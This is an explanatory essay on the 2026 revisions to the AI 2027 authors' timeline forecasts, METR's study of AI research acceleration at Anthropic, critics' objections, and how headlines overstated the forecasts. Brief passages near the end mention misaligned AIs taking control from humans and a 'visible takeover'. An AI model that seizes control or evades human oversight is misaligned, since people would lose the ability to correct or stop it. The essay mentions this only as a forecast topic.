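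In AI 2027, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 32. Dividing both numbers by these percentages gives rough new dates, if the pace stays the same throughout.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
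| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

For 65%, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave much the same answer, late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, they moved their estimate for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even that range ended years before 2034, the date newspapers had printed a month earlier.

In July they added a note raising the 65% to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the August rise may come from a change in what they counted, because they had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, on which AI had done badly. They also found some clear errors in the chapter on mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's. The chapter was more accurate about the gap between the two countries, with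 Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story.

### Earlier medians in April and August

In April, Kokotajlo reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his guess of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years of human work to one. That removes a little over one and a half doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He based this second change on his judgement of what the milestone requires, not on a measurement.

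In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, was giving a forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
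| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median moved only about seven months, but this put it back in 2027. Lifland's median was still more than two years later.

The team had also found a way to forecast coding automation that relies less on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extends the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

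log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

The full AI Futures Model gave AI 2027's lead author a date of about December 2027 for the Automated Coder. He moved his forecast one month earlier because a world running at 75% of the scenario's pace would reach that milestone in mid-2027.

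The team also adopted a single assumption about slowdowns for all its forecasts. Until then, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had left them out. From August, every forecast assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. A date given on that assumption can be right even if the event comes years later because governments or companies chose to wait. The change also makes comparisons with the team's earlier forecasts less exact.

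### AI 2040 and its label

Between the April and August updates, the project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". The foreword to their first scenario, by contrast, describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. In the new story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors think this should happen and consider it plausible enough to aim for.

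The label doesn't cover everything in the scenario. The claim that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the governments' action is a prediction, even though it appears inside a plan. The years in the two titles also mark different events, so someone who compared only the titles might wrongly report a thirteen-year delay. The year in AI 2027 is when AI research is automated if companies race ahead, and the year in AI 2040 is when superintelligence arrives after governments have held it back.

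That November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Kokotajlo in a single line that named the two scenarios together without explaining that one was a forecast and the other a plan. In the comments under the launch post, one reader asked why American politicians would have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. These are fair questions because a plan has to be feasible, but they don't show that its authors had predicted the wrong thing.

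### What METR found at Anthropic

The November forecasts are based largely on a report that METR published five days earlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and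 including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) thinks the central finding is significant despite its limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

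Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a wire report carried the same day, included little of that uncertainty. It stated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without giving a range or mentioning well-specified tasks.

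### "In 2027 After All"

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is roughly what one gets by treating the causes of a doubling as multiplying together and giving AI 80% of the effect:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

They calculated that this put AI's contribution to software research five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, that contribution had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. It could have grown very quickly in three months, but perhaps nobody could estimate it well at either date.

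All six authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast moved even more, by over two years in twelve weeks. His August median for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, had been January 2030. This shift was nearly as large as the change in Kokotajlo's AGI forecast that newspapers had reported as a delay, and it took less than a third of the time.

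The headline includes the hedge "looks like", but its "will" is stronger than "likely", and it omits the condition about a slowdown. "Intelligence explosion" is also vaguer than the milestones in the text. Readers could take it to include everything up to superintelligence, yet the authors gave even TED-AI only about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A few hours after publication, Lifland and colleagues added the subtitle "Our timelines have shortened", which is accurate but doesn't state the likelihood, the condition or the milestones.

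"After all" suggests that they had forecast 2027, abandoned that forecast and then been proved right. In January they had complained that reporters implied they had once been confident of 2027. In fact, they had neither been confident of that year nor ruled it out. The joke works only for readers who remember the year in the title, so the authors were now relying on the popular version of their forecast to announce a new one.

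### The methods and their doubts

The team combined several simple extrapolations with the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
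| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming AI can drive an intelligence explosion through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but this agreement is less reassuring because several methods use data about Anthropic. If the company's recent progress was unusual or METR misread it, several of the dates would be wrong together.

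The last method gives the earliest date, but it relies on a small and unusual part of the model because it keeps only the runs that match what happened. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the team's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if the model was sound and the world turned out to be one of its faster cases. If the model was wrong, those runs may be misleading about what comes next. The authors discussed possible faults, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions about which fault was to blame.

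By the same arithmetic as before, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. In one version of the calculation, the authors assumed that this factor had already been 1.2 in May. On that assumption, the low end of METR's range would mean that AI's contribution had not grown since May, and most of the case for an imminent takeoff would disappear.

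The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is the best support for the forecast because it doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own progress any further, though it does depend on the recent pace being real and lasting another year. The authors said at the top of the post that they were publishing quickly because it was urgent and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They wanted companies and governments to pause or slow development before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived. That explains the hurry, and perhaps the headline, but a forecast meant to prompt action still needs clear probabilities.

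### Critics and headlines

Tadepalli (2026) wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* after growing less comfortable with having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. Tadepalli is a careful critic and correctly reports the authors' range for TED-AI, in which the chance might be as low as 35%, but the next sentence turns it into a flat prediction: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027."

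Tadepalli's first objection is that METR studied only AI research. An AI could be superhuman at that and still lack the data it needs to match the best lawyers or biologists. People who expect AGI to take a long time often expect the delay at this stage, so METR's evidence shouldn't change their minds. This is a good objection to the 35–65% for TED-AI, but it doesn't apply to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

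A second objection is that the acceleration may have come from growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, progress would be 1.24 times as fast if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate and AI's help stayed the same.

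Tadepalli also doubts the claim by Anthropic's employees, in informal polls, that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the factor were even 7, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI had asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep its frontier AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was about 40%, which implies a factor of about 1.3. AI would then speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

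Combining that 12% with the factor of 1.24 from extra experiments makes progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. This matches METR's result with other developers included, but leaves much of the central estimate of 2 unexplained. The objections weaken the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. They weaken the straight-line extrapolation less, because it needs fast progress to continue but doesn't depend much on the cause. The self-reports matter mainly to two of the methods, and the authors had warned that such reports might be too optimistic.

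The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was closer to the authors' view. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should get shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and listed events that people confuse when they talk about timelines, including the first AI with a given ability, the point after which humans can no longer change course, a visible takeover and everyone's death.

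Mowshowitz counts a Superhuman AI Researcher as a form of superintelligence, while Tadepalli uses the word for TED-AI. AI 2027 defines the word more strictly than either. "Superintelligence in 2027" could therefore be likely, roughly an even bet, or less likely than that, depending on which definition a writer uses.

On 19 November the trade publication Defense One ran a headline on the same subject. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "Experts" is as vague here as in the descriptions of the 80,000 Hours video. But "may" and "as soon as" are appropriate for an event with a substantial chance of happening by then, and they make this headline more cautious than the authors' own.

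### Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. Larsen, one of AI 2027's authors, helped with the essay.

Two weeks later Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects AI to take longer. In the recording, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel told listeners that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years.

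Kokotajlo began his first answer by correcting the idea that he thought everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He said that, unless AI companies slowed down substantially, humans would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be in charge by then. In the race ending, likewise, the AI is effectively in control long before it kills anyone. He then called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and said that it might take until 2028 or 2029.

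Erdil mainly disagreed about whether a "software-only singularity" would follow, in which AIs find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and data, and each improvement helps them find the next. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil thought the evidence for such a long chain of improvements was too weak, and gave the singularity a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo thought rapid acceleration was more likely than not once research was automated. He expected AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

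In the written summary above the recording, Patel says that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year". This goes beyond what Kokotajlo said at the start. If "slightly more likely than not" means 55%, and superintelligence comes only after AI research is automated, the second step would need a 91% chance of happening before the year ended for superintelligence in 2027 to reach even odds:

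0.55 × 0.91 ≈ 0.50

The summary may still be fair to the end of the conversation, when the two guests gave their predictions for 2027 and Kokotajlo may have been more definite. Patel may also have been using "superintelligence" as he did in his essay, where he described it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is close to TED-AI, for which the top of the authors' range was 65%. But a few paragraphs earlier in the same summary, Patel describes Kokotajlo's view as a better-than-even chance of AIs more competent than any human expert "before 2029". That description includes a probability and allows an extra year, and it fits the opening exchange much better.
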